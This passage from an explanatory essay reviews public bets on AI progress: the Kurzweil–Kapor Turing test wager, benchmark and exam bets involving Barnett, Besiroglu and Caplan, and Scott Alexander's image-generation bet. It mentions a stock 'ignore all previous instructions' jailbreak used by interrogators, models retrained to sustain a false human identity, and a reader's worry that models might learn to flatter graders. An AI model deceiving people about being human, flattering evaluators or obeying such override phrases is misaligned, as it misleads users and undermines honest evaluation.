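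The Finnish games were long, but the typical judge asked only five questions, and every participant judged one game while answering questions in another. The sample was also small, and with 33 decided verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve with fewer games.

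| Test | Length of conversation | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bet's rules | 2 hours with each of four candidates | Three, chosen by the committee | Computer must fool two judges and match two of three foils |
| Eugene Goostman | 5 minutes | 30 | Fooled 33% |
| Jones and Bergen, first experiments | Up to 5 minutes, shared between two witnesses | 284 students and online participants | GPT-4.5 chosen in 73% of games |
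| Jones and Bergen, longer test | 15 minutes, shared between two witnesses | 205 online participants | GPT-5 chosen in 59% of games |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30–100 minutes, typically five questions | 36 volunteers | ChatGPT 5.2 chosen in 44% of games, 8% undecided |

All of these tests used text and allowed the machine to lie, as the bet does. None used a ranking or several human foils, recruited expert judges, or came near two hours of continuous questioning. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew a lot about language models were no better at spotting them. The tactics that seemed to help most were typing nonsense and trying a standard "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators tried this. A judge with eight hours and some preparation surely would, although the committee could ban it.

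People are worse at spotting machines in some other formats and better in others. In an earlier game described in *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a bot and recognized the bots 60% of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants comparing real group discussions with generated ones picked the real one 61% of the time. Speech is still much harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best system in English for a person 38% of the time, compared with 87% for actual people. The bet is text-only, so Kurzweil can win without a machine that sounds human.

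The studies also partly test Kapor's expectation that judges would expose the machine by asking about human experience. Jones and Bergen found this to be one of the least effective tactics. They suggested that models can easily imitate descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind because the training text contains so many of them. The Finnish judges were most often misled by colloquial language, which they took as a sign of a person, though questions about memories, feelings and tastes did help them a little. Segersven and Henttonen also cite an earlier test among rock climbers that fits Kapor's view better, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. A lack of tacit knowledge may still expose a machine when the judge and the foil share a demanding physical experience.

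### Where the bet stands

By late 2026 neither man appeared to have conceded, and there was no sign of a session under the bet's rules. Kurzweil, any committee member or the foundation can call a session before 2029, but if Kurzweil or a committee member calls it, that person has to raise the money. The foundation can refuse to run more than two sessions before the final one. In September 2026 itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that Kurzweil still stood by his forecast for around 2029.

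Forecasters favor Kurzweil to win, but disagree about how likely that is. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* stood at 85% in autumn 2025, with 525 participants. The odds were much lower that year on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. Two questions about the bet's test, listed beside the market *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at 52% and 55%.

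The gap is surprising because all these questions should have the same answer if a machine passes and nobody disputes it. The gap may exist because traders doubt that anyone will run the test properly or enter a suitable machine. On Metaculus, the median date for an AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029, only a few months before Kurzweil's deadline.

### Ability and willingness

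Companies train their chatbots to be honest about being AI, and a chatbot that admits this fails the test. Some people therefore argue that the bet measures whether a machine will pose as human more than whether it can. Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

The main obstacle in the experiments, though, was ability rather than willingness. GPT-4.5 scored 36% when told to convince the interrogator, and it did far better once the researchers also told it what sort of person to imitate. Bergen's explanation was that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what that required. This gap may already be closing, since ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions in the Finnish test.

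Whoever calls a session chooses the computer, and the rules allow any nonbiological hardware and software, so the bet doesn't depend on how companies set up their products. Kurzweil could use a model like LLaMa, whose weights anyone can download and retrain to keep up a false identity. This would take money and effort, and the strongest closed models might be unavailable for this, but he wouldn't need a chatbot company's cooperation.

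The objection is more convincing when applied to the abilities a machine would have to hide. Copeland (2000), in *The Turing Test*, observed that a clever computer would answer a large multiplication slowly and get it wrong. In 2002 Kapor thought the computer would struggle because of what it didn't know. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, however, interrogators were unusually accurate when their reason for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. Over two hours, a judge has many chances to notice that a candidate knows more about law, chemistry and Portuguese than one person would be likely to know.

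If the judges identified the computer that way, Kapor would win under the bet's literal terms, even though he had argued that machines would fall short of people. The rules can be changed if they prove inconsistent with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. But while both men are available, they must agree on any change, so Kapor could insist on the original terms.

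## Bets on benchmarks and exams, 2022–2023

In 2002 Kapor granted that a computer might one day get a perfect score on a college entrance exam. Twenty years later, researchers were measuring language models with similar exams. They call a fixed set of test questions or tasks a benchmark. To bet on one, the bettors agree on a score and wait for someone to publish a higher one, so they don't need a committee or human foils.

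Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who research trends in AI, offered such a bet in April 2022. They were responding to a LessWrong post that urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Its author thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capability levels within three to seven years.

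Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated and worried that it would push those leaders to act hastily. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 on slower progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) They would win if no more than one of seven milestones occurred by the deadline. Takers could choose January 1, 2026, at even odds, or January 1, 2030, at 3:1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favor.

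### The seven milestones

| Milestone | Threshold |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | More than 80% in every subject |
| Training compute | More than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices, to train one model |
| MATH, competition problems for high-school students | More than 90%, without a calculator |
| APPS, programming problems | More than 80% of the competition-level problems, with one attempt each |
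| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal |
| Dishwashing robot | Loads and unloads an ordinary dishwasher with errors in under 1% of tests, in less than 120% of a person's time |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

The terms were strict, especially for the two physical tasks. A video of a robot counted only if the robot's makers reported how often it failed and showed enough footage for a viewer to time at least ten dishes. Pre-programmed movements did not count. For the driving milestone, Tesla itself had to publish the error rate, including mistakes that a human driver corrected in time. On the benchmarks, Barnett and Besiroglu ruled out any model trained on test questions.

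Two people took the bet. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version.

Other readers only made predictions. One, who worked with robots, expected only one of the seven milestones, the $1 billion training run, to be met by 2030, but he turned down an offer to bet. Another expected all seven to be met by 2024. Both were badly wrong, which is some evidence that there was little agreement in 2022 about what these tests measured.

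### Did the bet contradict the post?

At full stakes, a taker of the 2030 version risked $3,000 to win $1,000, so the break-even probability was 75%. The post that Barnett and Besiroglu were criticizing had claimed only "more than 30%".

Several commenters pointed out that a person could agree with every word of the post and still turn the bet down. One said this was roughly his own position. He thought it was a fine bet to offer but couldn't see why it had been presented as a rebuttal. Another argued that even odds on most of the list by 2026 already amounted to a forecast of fast progress.

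Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance ought to think it much more likely that two of the seven would be met. He also pointed to the 2026 version of the bet, which needed only 50% confidence. He said he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes and computers couldn't do word problems.

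Critics argued that an AI able to operate a computer could attack banks and weapons systems without being able to wash dishes. The original post's author, who had by then retracted it, explained that driving and dishwashing require good video understanding and physical control, which a dangerously capable programmer might not have. In the scenario the author had imagined, only the MMLU and APPS milestones seemed likely. But those two would have been enough to win the bet against Barnett and Besiroglu, so Barnett's reply was stronger on this point than it looked.

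The yes side could win quite easily. If the seven milestones were independent and equally likely, each would need only a 23% chance for the probability of two or more to reach 50%, and a 34% chance for it to reach the 75% that a 2030 taker needed. Advances in AI tend to raise scores on several benchmarks at once, so the required chances were probably somewhat higher, but a taker still didn't have to believe that any particular milestone was likely.

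When Barnett announced the takers for the 2030 bet, he said that he expected to lose it but had made it because the expected value was positive. This means he put his chance of winning between 25% and 50%, so the offer was not a confident prediction of slow progress. He disagreed with the post mainly because he saw "a huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. He chose benchmarks for the bet because people who expected a sudden takeoff and people who expected a gradual one could both accept them.

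Others made the usual complaints that the stakes were small and that winnings would be useless after a catastrophe. Barnett and Besiroglu had anticipated part of the problem of waiting a long time, and offered to replace the single bet with a series of two-year contracts.

### Two concessions

Within three months Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored just over 50% on MATH. The best previous result was 6.9%.

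Barnett had relied on descriptions of MATH as a set of hard competition problems. When he later downloaded it, he found that a large share of the problems needed only routine calculation. The 6.9% record was also less informative than he had assumed, because it came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model. He lowered his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. These were the break-even probabilities, so by his own estimate he could no longer expect to profit from either bet. One of his opponents offered a second bet on something harder than MATH, but he declined.

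In November 2022 Barnett said he would probably lose. He conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he didn't think he had lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but OpenAI had not shown that it passed 80% in all 57 subjects. Readers were already claiming he had lost on weaker grounds. One cited a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, but the bet's terms concerned the cost of training a single model. Barnett did not look forward to years of such claims, and thought any win would probably be on a technicality.

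Besiroglu did not concede until December 23, 2023, and both men paid. One of the winners promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research and asked for the option to reverse the settlement if the world turned out unexpectedly well for everyone.

### Barnett's retrospective

Barnett later called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone who expected AGI to take decades. He was surprised that more people hadn't bet against him, and he reviewed his mistakes milestone by milestone.

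Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the existing trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years. (A reader thought this was too harsh, since ordinary people score about 35% and experts about 90%.) The computing used for the largest training runs had been doubling every six months. Another three and a half years at that rate would have brought seven doublings, an ample 128-fold increase.

The other tests had flaws he could have found by looking. He now estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems were routine. The paper on AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, had shown that a program could pass all the APPS tests for a problem and still be wrong. For the olympiad, he had relied on the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, a former contestant, who may have exaggerated how hard a gold medal is. He had wanted the driving threshold to be at about human level but hadn't worked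 out what that meant in miles, and 100,000 miles is less than most drivers cover in a lifetime.

He still defended his prediction about the dishwashing robot.

Most of these errors were about the tests, and only the first two were about the speed of AI. The loss is therefore weaker evidence against Barnett's general view than a tally would suggest, but it is also harder to excuse, because the questions were public and he could have read them in an afternoon. His opponents seem to have been no better informed. When a reader asked whether the shortage of takers showed that people didn't really believe in fast progress, Barnett answered that few of them had realized how weak the benchmarks were either.

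### Where the seven stand

If nobody had conceded, Barnett and Besiroglu would still have lost the 2026 bet, but only about five months before the deadline. In the two clearest cases, models passed 90% on MATH in 2024, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. Barnett had paid 28 months before the olympiad result.

It is less clear than commonly thought whether models have met the bet's terms on the other benchmarks. Average scores on MMLU are now around 90% or higher, but the terms required more than 80% in every subject, and labs seldom publish scores by subject. The answer key is also wrong for many of the virology questions, so a model that knew the right answers might still score below the threshold. The APPS problems long ago became too easy for programming systems, and labs moved on to harder ones, so few published scores are in the form the bet required.

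Barnett had foreseen this in a comment on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, where traders gave the pair an 8% chance in early 2025. He wrote that he would probably lose unless something weird happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks he had used. Labs have little reason to run a benchmark again once their models get nearly everything right, so the score a bettor is waiting for may never be produced.

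Training compute is ambiguous in a different way. 10³⁰ operations is still far more than any known training run has used. Leading labs may well have spent $1 billion at cloud prices on a single model, but they don't publish the cost of individual runs, so a judge would need to rely on an outside estimate.

Neither physical milestone appears to have been met. Companies have posted videos of robots loading and unloading dishwashers, but a video without failure rates doesn't meet the terms. Tesla's safety figures cover crashes, not the mistakes that drivers prevented. A robot or a car may already be able to pass without anyone having published the evidence. Still, Barnett's original skepticism has held up best on tasks that involve moving objects. In his retrospective, he abandoned his view on driving because the technology was "already quite good", which may have been an overcorrection.

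### Caplan's midterms

Nine months later, Barnett bet on the other side. In January 2023, Caplan gave ChatGPT, then two months old, the midterm from his labor economics course. His colleague Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their students. Caplan expected a C−, the grade he usually gives students who repeat relevant slogans without understanding them.

In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, Caplan gave ChatGPT 31 points out of 100. He marked harshly but set generous cutoffs: 60 or more was an A, 45–59 a B, 35–44 a C, 25–34 a D, and below 25 an F. Six questions required students to say whether a statement was true or false, for two points, and explain why, for eight. Two longer questions were worth 20 points each.

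The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought Caplan was missing the point. For most of Aaronson's life, a program that could earn a D on such an exam would have been science fiction, and he compared Caplan to someone unimpressed by a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan agreed that a D was impressive in some sense but couldn't get excited about it. Barnett, who by then worked at the research group Epoch AI, challenged Caplan to a bet.

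Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, set out the terms:

- By January 30, 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. It gets one attempt at each.
- Caplan grades the answers on the same scale as his students'. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five of the six, and an A− counts.
- Each side stakes $500. Barnett paid his in January 2023.
- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another agreed economist, who can throw the exam out and substitute the next most recent one.
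- If the economist excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his $500 back. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, Caplan's side keeps it.

The proponent paid first in this bet, unlike in the end-of-the-world bets, and this made the even odds worse for him. At the 7% return that Kaufman assumed, $500 grows to about $750 in six years. If winning brings Barnett his own $500 back plus Caplan's, he needs a 75% chance of winning to do as well, on average, as he would by investing the money. Caplan wrote that the terms already compensated Barnett for expected inflation, but the equal $500 stakes don't appear to include any such compensation.

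### The base-rate argument

Caplan bet out of a general skepticism about new technologies that had little to do with language models. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies "grossly" overpromise and underdeliver, and thought the enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria.

One reader objected that anyone who follows this rule will always predict failure, be right 95% of the time, and miss every technology that matters until it is too late to be useful. Another defended base rates as a starting point that a forecaster then adjusts. Caplan would then start at odds of 19:1 against, and evidence 19 times as likely from a real breakthrough as from a passing fad would bring him to even odds. The disagreement is then about how strong the evidence was in January 2023. AI had gone from barely coherent sentences to a D in economics within a few years, which was arguably quite strong evidence.

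Caplan's argument also doesn't match the bet, because his 95% is about technologies that disappoint the people who buy them. An AI could earn straight A's and still disappoint its buyers, so even a perfect base rate for hype would be little help in predicting exam grades.

### GPT-4 takes the exam

Caplan later said he had expected AI to get a C in 2023, a B within three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each exam had an independent 50% chance of an A, the AI would have a 7/64 (11%) chance of getting A's on at least five of the six. So Caplan probably thought he had an almost 90% chance of winning.

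Caplan's forecast held for about three months. A reader, Collin Gray, gave the same midterm to GPT-4, and Caplan awarded it 73 points in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett separately gave GPT-4 the exam, graded it himself, and reported a score of 66 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

| Question | ChatGPT, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Barnett |
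|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and labor demand (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Krugman on productivity and jobs (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Landsburg on open borders (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and schooling (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and productivity (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
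| Total | 31 | 73 | 66 |

The last two columns grade different answers, because GPT-4's responses vary between runs. On credit markets, it answered "false" for Caplan, which was wrong, and "true" for Barnett. Barnett still gave the lower score, although he stood to gain from an A and was not an economist. He said he had tried hard to imitate Caplan's nitpicking. Nothing here suggests that Caplan graded GPT-4 harshly to protect his $500.

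Caplan announced that base rates had "clearly failed" him. He refused to concede because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and he noted that inflation was shrinking the real value of any payment he would owe. To give the AI an 85–90% chance of at least five A's, he must have thought it had roughly a 90% chance on each exam, up from 50% three months earlier. Barnett was more cautious, writing that GPT-4 had got an A, but not by a huge margin, and that he wasn't yet sure it could win the bet.

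### Had the model seen the answers?

Caplan first suspected contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's training data. He had posted the midterm and his suggested answers on his blog in January. Knowledgeable friends assured him that GPT-4's training data predated the post, but he wanted a cleaner test.

In April, Caplan gave GPT-4 a midterm from a new course for which he had written no earlier exams. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class and above the 50 required for an A. "This is the real deal," he wrote, and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched Jesus's wounds.

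A model can't have memorized the answers to a new exam, but it can still score better by knowing the examiner's views. Some of Caplan's questions asked how he explained something. GPT-4 lost five points on a question about a universal basic income, partly because it hadn't recognized that the purpose of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. One reader said GPT-4 had lost points for disagreeing with Caplan's politics, and wondered whether the next generation of models would do well by working out how to flatter the grader.

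Steve Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, got a different result that same week. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (Landsburg, 2023), he gave GPT-4 four points out of 90 on questions from his recent finals. One question asks whether a hungry person should, for the good of society, buy an apple sold by a monopolist or a pear sold by a competitive industry at the same price. GPT-4 chose the pear because monopolies are inefficient. The right choice is the apple. A monopolist charges more than an item costs to produce, while competition drives price down to cost, so at equal prices the apple took fewer resources to produce.

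A year later, a stronger model did badly on some of the same questions. According to Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam* (2024), the questions aren't technically difficult, but the answer a student would get from the textbook is almost certainly wrong.

Landsburg had left a piece of information out of one question on his exam, and readers found an arithmetic mistake in his model answer to it. Correcting these errors would not have turned the AI's score of four into a pass. Whether an AI could pass an economics exam in April 2023 depended on whose exam it was, and Barnett was fortunate to have chosen Caplan's.

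Nobody can adjust a public benchmark to suit a bet, because everyone faces the same questions, but those questions sit on the internet for years, where they can end up in training data. One commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer cited a study that found signs of such contamination in MATH by changing the numbers in the problems. Another replied that the writers of such problems choose numbers that work out neatly, so changing them makes the problems harder for anyone. The second commenter also mentioned a new set of school-level problems, written to match an older benchmark, on which the GPT and Claude models showed little sign of having memorized the original. Some contamination is likely, but it can't explain most of the rise in MATH scores from 6.9% to over 90%.

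### A test that the opponent writes and grades

By late 2026 Caplan did not appear to have conceded the bet, which runs until January 2029. Manifold's traders gave him a 7% chance of winning in early 2025. He could still win, because five A's out of six is a demanding standard. Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026), in *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, noted that OpenAI's o3 model had received grades from A+ down to B when law professors marked its finals on the same curve as their students'. A model with grades in that range could lose the bet by getting two B's.

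Caplan also controls much of the test. He will write the exams and grade them knowing which answers came from a machine. He could grade blind by mixing the AI's answers in with the students', as several readers suggested, but the terms don't require it. If students use AI to study and their scores rise, the cutoff for an A could rise too. He could also start writing questions like Landsburg's, though there is no sign that he intends to. Barnett's protection is the right to appeal to Tabarrok, who had already been telling Caplan that he underrated AI. Tabarrok can exclude an unfair exam but can't change a grade, and a fifth exclusion would cancel the bet.

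Barnett also has some control, because he chooses the AI. The terms don't prohibit him from picking one trained on Caplan's books, blog and old exams. That would hardly be cheating, since a student could read the same material.

Barnett and Besiroglu's thresholds avoided this problem, since nobody had to trust an opponent's judgment about whether a model had scored 90% on MATH. But their bet depended on third parties to run the tests and publish the results, whereas Caplan can settle his in a week even if no lab is interested in undergraduate economics.

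### Exams and jobs

Both bets are open to the objection that an exam shows little about what an AI can do at work. One of Caplan's readers raised it as soon as he announced the terms, and another said he would rather bet on something with a market value, such as writing advertising copy or television scripts.

This objection is an odd one to raise with Caplan, whose book *The Case Against Education* argues that most of what students learn is useless on the job. In his view, employers pay for a degree mainly because it shows that the graduate is intelligent, hardworking and willing to conform. A student who gets an A in labor economics has probably also shown up on time for years, which a language model has not, so an employer should infer much less from the model's A. More recent benchmarks are meant to narrow the gap between exams and jobs by grading models on work from law, medicine, consulting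 and investment banking, although a well-specified task with a marking scheme still differs from a job.

Barnett gave separate forecasts for AI that passes exams and AI that transforms human life. After he conceded to Tomás B. and Helm-Burger, a reader told him that his forecast for AGI, then 2047, was obviously still too late. He answered that it depended on what AGI meant. If it meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median date had moved over two years from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically transforming human life, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He put this second date later because regulation, war and other obstacles could delay the effects of impressive software. He later bet Caplan on whether the world economy will grow by more than 30% in a single year, which tests the second forecast more directly (Caplan, in *Explosive Growth Bet*).

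## The bet on image generation, 2022–2025

Two months after Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer, the blogger Scott Alexander bet one of his readers $100 that image generators would soon be able to put the parts of a scene together correctly, an ability researchers call compositionality. To draw a red cube on a blue sphere, for example, a generator must include both objects, give each the right color, and put the cube on top.

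The bet grew out of Alexander's attempt to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator. He reported on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that every object he asked for seemed to change all the others. When he asked for the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a reindeer, Brahe appeared in a red and white cap like Santa Claus's. When he asked for a woman in a library and a raven with a key in its mouth, he got libraries with windows in them and no keys. He guessed that "a few months of future research" would fix such problems.

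### The dispute and the terms

A reader named Vitor disagreed. He thought DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, so it did well only when a request was vague enough for many pictures to fit. He called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

Alexander gave his reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. Alexander gave nine of them to a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's. He expected image models to improve in the same way, and predicted that a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would solve all of these problems.

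He first offered to bet on the raven picture alone. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Vitor asked for three successes out of five, with similarly complex prompts in different styles. (A prompt is the text that a user gives the model.) Alexander then proposed these:

- Stained glass: a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth
- Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
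- Digital art: a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On June 1, 2025, the bettors would give these prompts to the best image generator either could access, chosen by Alexander, and make ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and Gwern Branwen would judge if they disagreed.

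Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the test much easier, even though an image had to match the prompt in "every particular". If a model draws a scene correctly in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That reaches 50% when *p* is only 6.7%, so a model that got each scene right about one time in 15 would have had an even chance of winning the bet. Vitor had argued that compositionality needed something close to human-level AI, but a quite unreliable model could pass the test he agreed to.

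### The llama's bell

In September 2022, Alexander announced that he had won. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he gave DALL-E 2 no points out of five and Google's Imagen three, for the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Google did not allow Imagen to draw people, so he replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He admitted that his robot farmer was only "sort of" a farmer, but gave it the benefit of the doubt because the robots were not in the original bet.

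Many readers thought he was being too generous. Edwin Chen, head of Surge AI, which pays people to label data and grade AI output, offered his staff's help. Ten of them judged the images, and Surge AI reported that only the cat clearly passed.

The verdict on the llama depended heavily on how raters interpreted the picture. The prompt called for a bell on the llama's tail, and the best image showed a globe near its rump. Five of the ten raters accepted it. The others doubted that the globe was a bell, or thought the robot might be holding it, or thought the robot looked more like a teenager than a child. Surge had also shown people the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. For the llama, people guessed that the bell was meant to be around its neck or on its snout, and nobody guessed the tail. That seems a good way to settle such arguments, because someone who knows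 what a picture is supposed to show will tend to find it there.

Even if the llama had counted, Alexander would have been one short, because none of the raters thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the deadline.

The terms called for a single test in June 2025, so Alexander could not win early without Vitor's agreement, which he had not asked for.

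### Forecasts for 2023

Most forecasters expected Alexander to win soon. In December 2022, Metaculus opened the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), on whether a model would satisfy Chen within the next year. The community forecast, from 85 people, was 90%. Alexander later cited a prediction-market figure of 62%.

In January 2024, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reported that neither model met the bet's terms. DALL-E 3 scored two out of five and Midjourney scored zero. Nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures were right, as were two of its farmer pictures, though most of their basketballs were too orange. DALL-E 3 never put the bell near the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth.

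The fox pictures came close to matching the prompt. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut, who wasn't quite holding it. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but the red patch on its mouth didn't look like lipstick. Chen again asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe the pictures, and they took the red patch for a tongue or a cherry.

This lowered the forecasters' scores a lot. When the answer is no, a 90% forecast of yes scores log₂ 0.10, or −3.32 bits, which is 2.32 bits worse than a 50% forecast. If Chen had accepted one fox, the same forecast would have scored −0.15 bits. So the log score can depend heavily on a judge's opinion of a single picture. But the forecasters knew that Chen would be the judge and had seen how strict he was, so they should have assigned a higher probability to another near miss.

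Alexander's prediction about DALL-E 3 also failed, and the failures on the llama and the raven had nothing to do with strict marking.

### GPT-4o wins the bet

By late 2024 another Google model, Imagen 3, was good enough that people disagreed about its score. One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought it got every scene right except the raven, where it kept putting the woman in front of a stained-glass window instead of making the picture itself stained glass. Alexander thought the fox's lipstick was missing too, so he counted three correct scenes. He tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no answer, and let the bet continue.

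On June 1, 2025, a reader generated the pictures with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all five were right on the first try. Branwen agreed that Alexander had "clearly won", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. He accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. One commenter would have counted only four pictures as right, because the lead lines in the stained glass didn't join up properly, but four was also enough to win the bet.

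| Test | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Basketball | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022 | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Imagen, September 2022, by Alexander's count | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Imagen, September 2022, by the raters' count | No | Yes | Split | No | No | 1 |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024, by Alexander's count | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
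| GPT-4o, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

Alexander, who took the yes side, had expected to win within a few months. His clear win came three years later, on the day of the deadline.

It is also uncertain whether making models larger fixed the problem. DALL-E 2 used diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that GPT-4o no longer used this method and produced images within the same model that handled the text. The result therefore supports Alexander's view that ordinary progress would be enough, but it is weaker evidence that scale alone was enough.

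### Marcus's objection

Alexander's post said he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus objected to the word "master". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he agreed that Alexander had won the bet but accused him of proving a modest claim and then celebrating an ambitious one. Marcus had thought it a "stupid bet" from the start, because developers can gather extra training data for any known problem without finding a general solution. The five prompts had been public for three years.

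Marcus said he needed only a few minutes to find prompts that GPT-4o failed on. One described five characters on a stage: a person with only one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor with a wheelless bicycle. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus acknowledged that GPT-4o was "markedly better" than DALL-E 2, and that it had correctly drawn a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

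Alexander's successes and Marcus's failures could come from the same model, because Alexander needed three good images out of 50, on different prompts, while Marcus needed one bad image and could choose which prompts to try. Suppose a model draws such scenes correctly half the time. It would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing all ten attempts at any one prompt, so Alexander would almost certainly win the bet. The same model would also get about half of new prompts wrong on the first attempt.

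GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, because it needed only one attempt at each prompt. But five prompts are a small sample. A model that was right 60% of the time would get all five right about 8% of the time, and any leak of the prompts into its training data would raise that chance.

### Alexander's reply

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander replied that he had already addressed most of this. His victory post included a prompt that GPT-4o still got wrong: a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. GPT-4o drew the raven almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected the problem to go away once models could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue.

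He responded to the contamination concern by saying that GPT-4o did about as well on new prompts of the same difficulty. Readers' experiments support him. One reader suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow and found the result convincing. Another got a horse riding a cowboy, and a correct stack of colored blocks adapted from an example Marcus had used. These tests were few and informal, but they are better evidence than the original five prompts because nobody could have trained on them.

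Alexander was less convincing when he argued in the comments that the bet could hardly have affected the training data because only AIs had made images for it. Surge had asked its staff to draw robot farmers holding red basketballs in cathedrals, and published several of the drawings in 2022. But a few drawings among billions of images would probably make no difference.

The readers also disagreed about which failures count. Marcus complained in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 could not draw a watch showing 3:20, because watches in advertisements nearly always show 10:10. A commenter on Alexander's post asked ChatGPT for code to draw the same watch. The hands were still wrong, but they were no longer at 10:10, and Claude got the code more or less right. The commenter concluded that the models understood the request but had trouble producing the image. This is plausible for watches,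 but someone who wants a picture of a watch showing 3:20 still gets the wrong picture.

This dispute reflects a disagreement about what people can do. Alexander wrote that a smart human can complete an "arbitrarily complicated prompt", and several readers objected that nobody can. Anyone would make mistakes on a 10,000-word prompt, especially if the objects had to fit together in awkward ways. If people also fail beyond some level of complexity, a model that fails on a harder prompt may differ from them only in having a lower limit. Failures on Marcus's examples are more damaging than failures on very long prompts would be, because a child could see at once that a bear has two heads instead of three.

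### Vitor's concession

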